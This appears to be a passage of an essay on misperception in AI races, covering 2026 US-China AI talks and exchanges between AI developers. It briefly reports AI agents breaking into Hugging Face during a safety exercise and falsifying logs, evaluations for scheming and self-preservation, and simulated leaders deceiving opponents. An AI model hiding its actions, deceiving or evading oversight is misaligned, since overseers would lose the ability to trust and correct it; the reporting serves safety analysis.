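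*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck, whereas Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the highest score always wins. A lead matters more in the 2023 model when a number called decisiveness is higher. A state that leads by 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time if decisiveness is 1, 73 per cent if it is 5, and 98 per cent if it is 20.

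Sharing information leads rivals to compete less if they discover that they are far apart. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But rivals who discover that they are close cut safety to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is usually stronger, so public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive.

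It isn't clear how decisive the AI race is or how much enmity it involves. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology is a new version of an existing one, because states then know how to turn effort into progress. Much of AI development fits this description. But enmity may be lower than talk of a race implies. According to CNAS, the first state to build human-level AI would still have to turn it into wealth and power, which might not work, so coming second may do a state less harm than governments fear.

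These models cover only accidents, but a government that doesn't know its rival's capabilities can also start a war because it wrongly believes the rival is about to gain a decisive weapon. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is the long period of uncertainty before human-level AI, and that faster and more open development might be safer. In the same collection, Miles Brundage replies that fast competition makes companies and countries cut corners. Both could be right, since Kreps is mainly worried about miscalculation and Brundage about safety.

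The models also assume that rivals cannot agree to keep their safety levels up. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy about capabilities can make such an agreement harder to reach by interfering with trust. Rivals might avoid this problem by verifying precautions before they compare capabilities. For example, A and B could agree on a set of safety tests and use a check that reports whether each side's newest model has passed, but not how capable it is. Each would learn that the other was not cutting corners on those tests without learning how close the race was.

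## What are the United States and China doing about misperception over AI?

A and B could agree to compare safety tests only after talking at length about what each feared. The United States and China have barely begun that conversation. In 2026 their presidents agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to open an incident channel, a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The two governments sometimes describe what they agreed differently.

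### The talks before 2026

Experts started talking before officials did. In 2019 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing began an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. Their work included a shared glossary, which was needed because, according to Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, "AI" in many US-China meetings meant everything from self-driving cars and face-swapping apps to autonomous weapons. Two delegations could therefore agree to limit "AI" while meaning different technologies.

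Official talks go back to November 2023, when President Biden and Xi Jinping met in California. The White House said afterwards that the talks would address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety. China's official news agency, Xinhua, was more guarded and listed a dialogue on AI among the areas where the two leaders would cooperate more. Brookings warned that without common objectives the channel could become a forum for "ritual airing of grievances".

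The United States and China held their first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) blames this mismatch for the discussion's drift into politics and trade. Afterwards, the US government said it had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese government said it had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry.

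In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Before the Geneva talks, Brookings had suggested this as a possible early success. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither side's policy depended on the other's, and that the governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. A statement this easy to make could only slightly reassure planners who suspected the other side of automating its launch decisions.

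Official contact on AI safety then stopped until 2026. Unofficial dialogues continued, and *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025) notes that their number had grown. Participants in one of them met in October 2025 and recommended, in a joint text published by the National Committee on US-China Relations (2026), that the two countries keep discussing AI safety despite their major differences.

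MacCarthy and Schonander date the revival of official talks to 7 April 2026. That day the American developer Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws, and that the company would not release it to the public. When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed that their governments would talk about AI. According to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the agreement promised to end a two-year freeze.

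Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who speaks for the American side on these talks, said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices for keeping powerful models away from "nonstate actors". Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun, quoted by Domino Theory, described a different purpose, saying that AI should contribute more to human civilisation and the common welfare. These aims are compatible, but an official briefed to discuss terrorists and hackers would be poorly prepared to discuss sharing the benefits of AI. A mismatch of this kind had already spoiled a meeting in Geneva.

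Some Americans also had a less friendly reason to want the talks. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, told an audience in July that dialogue lets the United States see where Chinese AI is going, what has failed and where its vulnerabilities lie, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This kind of perspective-seeking would probably make American estimates more accurate, but it also gives Chinese delegates who learn of such remarks a reason to say less.

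### The incident channel

Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York in September. On September 20, he told reporters that the AI dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's commerce ministry described the same conversation as part of the regular trade talks. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson called it the two countries' first dialogue on AI, although they had already discussed AI in Geneva.

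Trump and Xi confirmed both arrangements in Washington a few days later. The White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments announced the channel and faster work on crisis communications between their armed forces.

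The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Chinese accounts have mostly kept to "artificial intelligence", as in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece from late November. The wording matters because researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human, so a channel for "super intelligence incidents" could be taken to exclude a less capable program that shuts down a hospital.

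Neither government has published a list of what counts as an incident. Experts interviewed for Voice of America's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested several criteria. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings would look for serious physical or economic harm. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and thought both leaders should be told quickly about anything involving the control of nuclear weapons.

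Triolo's trigger is plausible. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American AI platform, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they were doing. If they had broken into a Chinese hospital network instead, officials in Beijing would have seen hundreds of programs from the United States hiding their activity, and the safety exercise would have sounded like a poor excuse.

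Triolo thinks each government first needs rules requiring its AI companies to report serious incidents, because Washington can't warn Beijing about an incident it hasn't heard of. These rules matter more than they may seem to, because once the two governments have a channel, silence on it is also evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China finds an American AI agent in its power grid and at first thinks an accident and an attack equally likely. After an accident, the US government calls whenever the company has told it what happened. After an attack, it calls with a cover story 20 per cent of the time.

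| Chance that it was an accident | Companies report 90% of accidents | Companies report 50% |
|---|---|---|
| China gets a call | 82% | 71% |
| China gets no call | 11% | 38% |

A call is more reassuring when companies report accidents reliably, but silence is then stronger evidence of an attack. This is dangerous if one government is wrong about how reliably the other's companies report. If China believes that American companies report nine accidents in ten when they report only half, it will treat silence as near proof of an attack, although the chance of an accident is still more than one in three. It would help if the two governments told each other how their domestic reporting works and how often it fails.

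Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, thinks the channel could become the first US-China mechanism made specifically for AI crises. In The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, he says the two sides need only recognise that they are both vulnerable; they do not have to trust each other first. Named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures would help clarify facts and intentions early. The newspaper's assessment is less hopeful, because earlier direct lines between the two countries have a patchy record. After the Belgrade embassy bombing in 1999, for example, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

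### What did the presidents agree in Shenzhen?

The presidents next met on 19 November 2026, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. In a speech in New York nine days earlier, Bessent had said the new dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", which is the closest any American official has come to describing misperception as the problem. Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) adds that he expected the two sides to share how they test advanced models before release.

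The day after the meeting, Bessent announced on television that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he described the agreement in three ways: humans should take part in "any military decisions" AI makes, AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

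These are different promises. If a general approved an offensive and drones then chose their own targets for a week, that would break the first promise but keep the third. Whether it broke the second would depend on whether a single strike is a major action. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

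The understanding was also missing from the written statements released after the talks, according to VOA. The Global Times (2026), drawing on Xinhua, reported that Xi had called for both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control at all times. He may have meant this to cover weapons. But an American who read Bessent's interview would think China had accepted a military rule that a Chinese reader of the Global Times would not know existed. If a Chinese drone swarm later picks its own targets, Washington may accuse Beijing of breaking a promise that Beijing does not think it made. Brezhnev and Nixon had the same problem with their agreement to consult each other.

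Trump told reporters that the two leaders had agreed on "joint guardrails", then said that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, a repost of an Epoch Times report). In Shenzhen he had opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. A Chinese analyst could cite these remarks to support almost any view of American policy.

It is not clear whether the round of talks due by November took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had confirmed it for the 27th and were working out the agenda and participants. Caixin still described it as due on the 24th. Any outcome was still unknown on 5 December.

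The two countries' armed forces meet more often. Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that they were also working on a memorandum on preventing accidents, but that progress was slow because American officials disagreed among themselves. Such disagreements mean that the United States may not have a single intention.

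Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December. On 5 December Trump said that Xi would attend and that they understood each other very well (Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026)). They also have trade to discuss, since the truce between the two countries runs out on 10 January and Washington announced plans in late November for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods (VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026)).

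### Chips and copying

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. The rule targets data centres outside China that rent computing power to Chinese companies, letting those companies use chips they were not allowed to import. It took effect on the day the presidents met, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

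Bessent presented the policy as self-defence, saying that attackers were already using dangerous Chinese models and that the best protection was for American laboratories to stay ahead. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, and on 1 December a commerce ministry spokesperson called it an attempt to suppress the development of Chinese AI (蕭, in *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白 對中國法規污蔑抹黑*).

The two explanations fit together. If American safety requires a lead, it also requires China to stay behind, and a Chinese official can find this threatening without misperceiving anything. Both governments have publicly described this security dilemma, each from its own side. If a role-reversal exchange led a Chinese delegate to say "you want to stay ahead of us," the American delegates would immediately agree.

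Chinese officials could still be wrong about how far the aim extends. On the same day as the commerce ministry's statement, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, told an audience in Washington that the United States was not "pursuing the strangulation of China". He said it insisted only on a favourable balance of power in the region, and that he thought the Chinese understood this. Colby was talking about China as a whole and the ministry about one industry, so both may have meant what they said. But Colby was guessing at what the Chinese believed, and the ministry's statement suggests that some Chinese officials would not have accepted his guess as accurate.

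American officials may be misreading China's motives for releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify. Almost all of China's models are open. MacCarthy and Schonander say the aim is to get them into as many products as possible at home and abroad, and they expect China to treat any pressure to restrict them as an attempt to hold back its industry. The Trump administration's July 2025 AI plan praises American open models for their "geostrategic value". Bronfenbrenner's pupils similarly judged roadside trees according to which country they were in. American officials could still be right about the risk of Chinese open models, because a downloaded model can lose its safeguards whatever its developer intended.

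On 8 September, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The firms included DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. China called the accusation groundless. Bessent and He held their talks less than two weeks later.

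This dispute involves at least three claims: that the firms copied, that officials knew, and that officials approved. Developers can find evidence of copying because they can see which accounts sent their models millions of questions. American companies could show some of these records to a Chinese delegation, but that would help the firms avoid detection next time. Washington's only evidence for the other two claims, which concern what people in Beijing knew and wanted, is intelligence that it will not share. Beijing has offered only a denial, which it would also have issued if the charge were true.

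### Is it a race?

Chinese commentators often object to the American habit of calling AI a race. George Chen, a partner at the American advisory firm The Asia Group, told The Straits Times that China sees a "zero sum" mindset in Washington as the main problem, because the United States wants to widen the gap between the two countries. *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial in China's main English-language state newspaper, China Daily, accused Washington of contradicting itself by urging cooperation on AI while restricting exports, and asked it not to politicise technology or divide the world into blocs. The editorial called for putting cooperation first and keeping rivalry within bounds, rather than ending competition.

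The objection has merit. "Whoever wins SI wins" implies that coming second is worth nothing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that believe this cut their safety precautions the most. If each government privately thinks second place would be tolerable but believes its rival disagrees, both will race harder than they want to, and satellite photographs will not reveal the mistake.

But China, as the side that is behind, has its own reasons to dislike the word "race". If everyone stopped treating AI as a race, the United States would have less reason to restrict chips, and China would catch up faster. Chris McGuire, a former official on Biden's National Security Council, told a panel, VOA reported, that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* draws a parallel with nuclear weapons, where China appears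 to be building towards parity instead of negotiating limits from behind. If the parallel holds, Chinese officials may reject the language of racing while expecting serious talks on limits only after they have caught up.

### Talking without bargaining

In the boldest American proposals, the two governments would trade concessions. McGuire wants agreements that constrain China's development of AI and put modest limits on American capabilities. Triolo wants the governments to define red lines for cyber operations, biological risks and military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander think both proposals are too ambitious. They want technical experts from each government to meet regularly and explain how they test models for a short list of dangers, such as help with cyber attacks or with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and what they do to reduce them. The two sides would not negotiate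 or trade precautions, and export controls and Chinese access to American models would stay off the agenda.

They take the word "parallel" from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment and model the approach on the 2024 nuclear statement. The approach makes sense when a precaution saves a country more than it costs. If testing a new model costs a country 1 and saves it 3 in avoided accidents, it should test regardless of what its rival does. All it can gain from talking is better tests, and two governments can exchange that kind of knowledge without trusting each other.

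An exchange that requires neither side to give anything up cannot settle a stag hunt, because it provides very little evidence of the other side's restraint. MacCarthy and Schonander partly allow for this, since they expect red lines to become possible after a period of confidence-building. A long record of accurate technical reports might persuade a government that its rival's experts are honest, but it would not show what the rival's leaders plan to do.

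It may also be hard to keep chips off the agenda. China's commerce ministry says that the AI dialogue takes place under the trade consultations, and the officials in charge on both sides, Bessent and He, spend much of their time on tariffs and export controls. They have the seniority that MacCarthy and Schonander ask for, but it is not yet clear whether people who understand cyber attacks and model testing will join them in the next round.

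Proposals for the agenda differ in subject as well as ambition. After the 2023 agreement, Tsinghua researchers expected more from talks on social governance and fighting crime and terrorism than from talks on defence (*What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*, published in translation by CSIS). Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, thinks the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. ChinaTalk asked two groups of experts to rate twelve possible topics from 1 to 5, with separate scores for feasibility and value. One group consisted of veterans of official dialogues under Obama, Trump and Biden, and the other of participants in unofficial talks on AI safety.

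Separating the two scores is useful because the topics easiest to agree on may do little to reduce the gravest dangers. Biden and Xi agreed on human control over nuclear weapons, so that topic was clearly feasible. Limits on what either country builds would be far more useful if both countries kept to them, but McGuire, who favours some limits, suspects that the modest results of the September summit are already close to the most the relationship allows.

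Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, warn that even in unofficial conversations, participants could spread knowledge about building dangerous systems or accidentally reveal what their own side's systems can do. For example, a delegate who explains how a laboratory tests whether its model can help with bioweapons has to say something about what such help would look like.

### How close is this to role reversal?

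No official on either side has described the talks as role reversal. Some of the pieces are there, as the public record up to 5 December 2026 suggests:

| Step | The US-China talks |
|---|---|
| Each side explains its own concerns | Yes, at the talks and often in public |
| Each side states the other's position | No public sign of this |
| The other side corrects the statement until it accepts it | No public sign of this, and the two accounts of Shenzhen differ |
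| Each side says when the other's fears would be justified | No public sign of this |
| A direct way to correct misreadings during a crisis | Agreed in September, with no published rules |
| Checks that do not rely on the other side's word | None announced for AI |

The second and third rows are the central steps of the method, and they need almost no resources. Officials preparing for Florida could begin with Bessent's announcement. An American official would state what China agreed to in Shenzhen, and a Chinese official would accept or correct the statement. If the Chinese official replied that Xi had endorsed human control in general but no rule about operations, the Americans would have to drop a talking point, but they would know how China understood the agreement.

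The chip rule would be a harder test. An American delegate might say that China sees the rule as a plan to keep it permanently behind, and the safety talks as a way to make that plan look respectable. A Chinese delegate might say that Americans believe Chinese laboratories copied American models and then gave the copies to hackers. Neither government would like hearing this, and in Johnson's experiment, men whose positions were incompatible felt less well understood after reversing roles. Such a session would therefore be better held in private by experts or deputies, because a president who presented a rival's case would make headlines the next day.

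The unofficial dialogues are better placed to try. The National Committee's participants have already written a joint text, so each side had to accept how the text described its position. They could write similar texts on the subjects over which the two governments accuse each other, as Kelman's groups did with refugees, but this would help only if people at home read them.

### Playing the other side

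People can also play a rival in a game. In Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and technology companies, and choose what to develop, what to regulate and whom to deal with as AI advances from turn to turn. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. In these games, races between teams tended to be destabilising. Players often reached international agreements, which then came under strain, and theft of AI systems made cybersecurity important. Unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

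These are the impressions of people who ran the games, and the rules shaped what they saw. If the designers make theft easy, cybersecurity will matter. The games can show players how quickly a race may follow from reasonable decisions. Players learn much less about China because, as in other war games, nobody from the other side is there to object. The same is true of RAND's Breakwater, a 2026 game that also puts players in a rival's seat. A team that plays China aggressively may leave more certain that China is aggressive, even though its only evidence is how it played.

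Chinese experts could provide the missing correction by telling the team playing China, after each turn, which of its moves seemed wrong and why. An American group could do the same for games in Beijing. The disagreements would probably be more useful than the final score.

Language models are a cheaper but so far unreliable substitute for a foreign leader. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had language models simulate the teams. The models agreed with the humans on the broad course of action but differed on particular moves, and could be more aggressive. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, which suggests that such simulations are not much use for predicting how a particular leader, such as Xi,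 would act.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises. The models reasoned at length about what the other side believed and tried to deceive it. Threats more often provoked escalation than compliance, and no model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, whereas Khrushchev and Kennedy both made concessions over Cuba. Models have improved a great deal since then, and a current one might write a more convincing Chinese objection to the chip rule than most American officials could. Officials could usefully practice against it before a meeting, though it would not have access to what Xi told Trump in Shenzhen.

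## Can AI developers use these methods with each other?

AI companies can buy each other's products, which lets them study each other in a way that governments can't. Anyone at OpenAI can open an account with its competitor Anthropic and question a released model for weeks. Companies are more likely to misjudge what a competitor has not yet released, when the release will come, how carefully the competitor works, and whether it would slow down if others did.

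Outsiders long overestimated how much computing power the biggest models needed. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 had each taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A competitor that blamed its lag on a shortage of chips might have bought more chips when it needed better methods.

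Safety practice is harder to see. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman complained of making safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, and they said the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A company that assumes its competitors never make such sacrifices has a reason to stop making them.

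Companies also form impressions from what job candidates tell them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over. The blogger thezvi worries in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates may name a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would give the other company a false idea of what recruits care about.

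A developer's willingness to slow down may be the easiest thing to misjudge. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, recalls that Anthropic's first promise to slow down applied only if every competitor did the same, and calls it a promise that Anthropic would never have to keep. That may be right, but several companies could sincerely make the same offer and all keep racing because each is waiting for the others, as in the stag hunt.

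### Testing each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Each company used the other's public API, and each switched off some of its external filters that would have blocked the other's tests. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and could not use any test that required reading a model's private reasoning.

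An AI agent built on Claude did much of the work, playing the user in thousands of simulated conversations while a second copy of Claude scored the results. The researchers looked for flattery, help with crimes, attempts at self-preservation and the ability to get around human oversight. They judged that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than expected to help simulated users with plainly harmful requests. Every model except o3 was prone to flattery, including Anthropic's.

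OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in four areas:

| Area | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Obeying the developer's instructions over a user's | Claude did slightly better than o3 |
| Resisting tricks meant to defeat safeguards | Claude did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| Inventing facts | Claude refused up to 70 per cent of the questions; o3 and o4-mini refused fewer but invented more |
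| Scheming | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best |

The comparisons are rough because each company used tools made for its own models. Anthropic's set-up suited Claude, which is almost certainly why GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using software tools in about 6 per cent of conversations. One of OpenAI's tests also favoured Claude, because it replayed attacks that OpenAI's staff had devised against OpenAI's models. Claude resisted them well, as OpenAI expected.

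The exercise could correct a company's misperception of how a competitor's released models behave. Anthropic's praise for o3 is fairly convincing because the company gained nothing commercially from it. Anthropic has published several of its tests, so an outsider could repeat some of the work, but not with the filters off. The exercise revealed little about unreleased models. OpenAI launched GPT-5 after the testing and before the reports came out, so by then the results described OpenAI's previous generation of models.

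The companies also exchanged results before publishing them, to reduce the chance of major misunderstandings. This resembles the correcting step in role reversal, but the results were about how the models behaved, and neither company had to describe what the other wanted or feared.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not seem to have repeated the exercise. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported on a proposed agreement. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, describes the talks as continuing and lists the terms as a binding contract, access to commercial models only, and a ban on keeping the data. Two days later Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the deal had reached the contract stage and was then abandoned. Bowman and colleagues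 had expected joint exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because they take a lot of organising and the testers don't know the other company's models well.

### A common yardstick

The second exchange was about how to measure progress. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits they will not cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* bases the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it has not seen. Altman and Brockman endorsed the idea eight days later.

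Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called loss, and a lower number is better. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on a sample of OpenAI's own code, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 37 per cent, and the model at 0.76 gave it about 47 per cent. Pachocki expects further leaps in ability between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

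OpenAI published the scores of 13 models, information that developers usually treat as a trade secret, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A competitor relying on the old trend would have expected a fall of 0.06 to take almost three years, but at the new pace it takes less than five months.

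Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own curve "in kind", but argued that loss is a poor basis for a limit because it measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and carry out tasks.

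IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the figures Kaplan used, which set OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index:

| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that developers could game the measure. A company under a limit would want its loss to look high. The company could, for instance, leave some material out of the first stage and teach it in the second, or do more reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for cheating if the tasks are badly designed.

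These are good arguments against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" and listed several of the same weaknesses himself. Kaplan's opening paragraph restates the proposal accurately, while IT之家's summary leaves out the other measurements and has Pachocki calling for loss itself as the speed limit. The two scientists may therefore agree more than readers of the news would think, though they still disagree about how central loss should be. Kaplan would rather combine capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research.

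The exchange could correct misperceptions about the pace of a competitor's progress, and it gave each company a clearer idea of what kind of limit the other might accept. It is weaker evidence that either would obey a limit, because a company that planned to race could also publish an impressive curve to attract investors and recruits. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), which cites Reuters, the proposal does not specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

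Outsiders can't check the curves either. OpenAI measured loss on private code and Anthropic on its own data, so the heights of the two curves can't be compared. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi adds that models that split text into tokens differently get different scores. An outside evaluator could solve both problems by running each company's model on the same secret text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens.

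### Disclosing a result without the method

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They did not name the algorithms, publish their methods or give exact dates of the discoveries. Joint statements by the two companies are rare, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), an AFP report in Khaleej Times.

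The statement corrects a possible misperception about capabilities. Developers and governments that thought AI could not yet find such flaws now know that it can, and neither company can believe that it alone has the ability. But without the dates, outsiders cannot tell which company was ahead or by how much. That may be for the best, since some of the race models discussed earlier predict that companies cut safety when they learn the race is close.

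An outsider can't check the mathematics without seeing it. But on 2 December the National Security Agency called for a faster move to newer encryption standards, and the companies say its announcement referred to their discoveries. They have also promised to move their own systems to those standards by the middle of 2027, years earlier than planned. Anyone will be able to check part of that promise by connecting to the companies' public servers with a browser and seeing which algorithms they use.

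The companies could prove more without publishing the method. If the weakness is practical enough, a sceptic could encrypt a message with an affected algorithm and ask them to read it. But this would reveal which algorithm was weak, and attackers could concentrate on it before everyone had replaced it. Even an announcement without details helps attackers a little, since people search harder for a flaw they know exists.

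### What a role reversal between developers would involve

None of these exchanges was a role reversal. One between two developers might look like the following, which is a constructed proposal.

Two developers, Alder and Birch, have each said publicly that they would delay their most capable model if the other did, but neither has done so. Each sends its head of safety, a lawyer, and the person who decides when training runs start to a meeting. Nobody from sales attends. An evaluator that already tests both companies' models leads the meeting, and the lawyers agree beforehand that nobody will discuss prices, customers or launch dates.

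Alder's head of safety first says that Birch wants a delay because it is behind and needs time to catch up. Birch rejects this and says it made the offer because its security team can't yet protect the new model from theft. It has held back because it doesn't think Alder would really delay, since Alder would stop selling its model but could keep using it to build the next one. After another attempt, Birch accepts the summary that it will delay if Alder also stops using the model for research and someone other than Alder can confirm this.

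Birch then says that Alder's offer was publicity. Alder replies that it meant the offer, but expects its best researchers to leave for Birch if work stops. Alder adds that it had assumed, as most newspapers did, that a "delay" meant a delay in release. Birch restates this until Alder is satisfied.

They then go through Rapoport's remaining steps. Birch grants that Alder's fear would be justified if Birch recruited from Alder during a delay. Alder grants that a company could use an unreleased model to extend its lead. Both admit that they announced their offers to the press before mentioning them to each other.

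Finally, each company says what evidence would convince it. The evaluator could check records of which projects use the new model and report only whether any of them is research on its successor. Each company then decides for itself what to do. They don't sign an agreement to delay their products, because competition law makes that risky.

Developers have to choose the subject carefully, because a correction can reveal a secret. If Alder guesses that Birch's next model will be ready in March, Birch reveals something whether it accepts the guess or corrects it. Role reversal therefore suits definitions, fears and conditions better than capabilities or dates, which an evaluator can check in private.

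A meeting of two companies would also leave out the rest of the industry. Suppose a developer has five competitors, and restraint fails if any one of them races. If the developer is 90 per cent sure that each will hold back, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all five hold back is 59 per cent. To reach the two-thirds threshold in the stag hunt, it would have to be about 92 per cent sure of each.

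### Competition law, secrets and investors

States can benefit their citizens by agreeing to build fewer missiles, but companies that agree to hold back a better product may be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the European Union has a similar rule. In the United States, customers who lose money because of an illegal agreement can sue for three times their losses.

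A safety motive is not a reliable defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court rejected this as a reason for suppressing competition. Courts are usually more lenient towards joint research and technical standards, so developers take much less legal risk by testing each other's released models than by agreeing on a limit. Exchanging launch dates is risky even without an agreement, because a court may treat the exchange as evidence of one.

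Companies can reduce the legal risk by asking the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, or by acting alone. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to build a better one. He also wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. Such a law would remove both the legal risk and the fear of being the only one to wait. Rival states have no common legislature to pass one.

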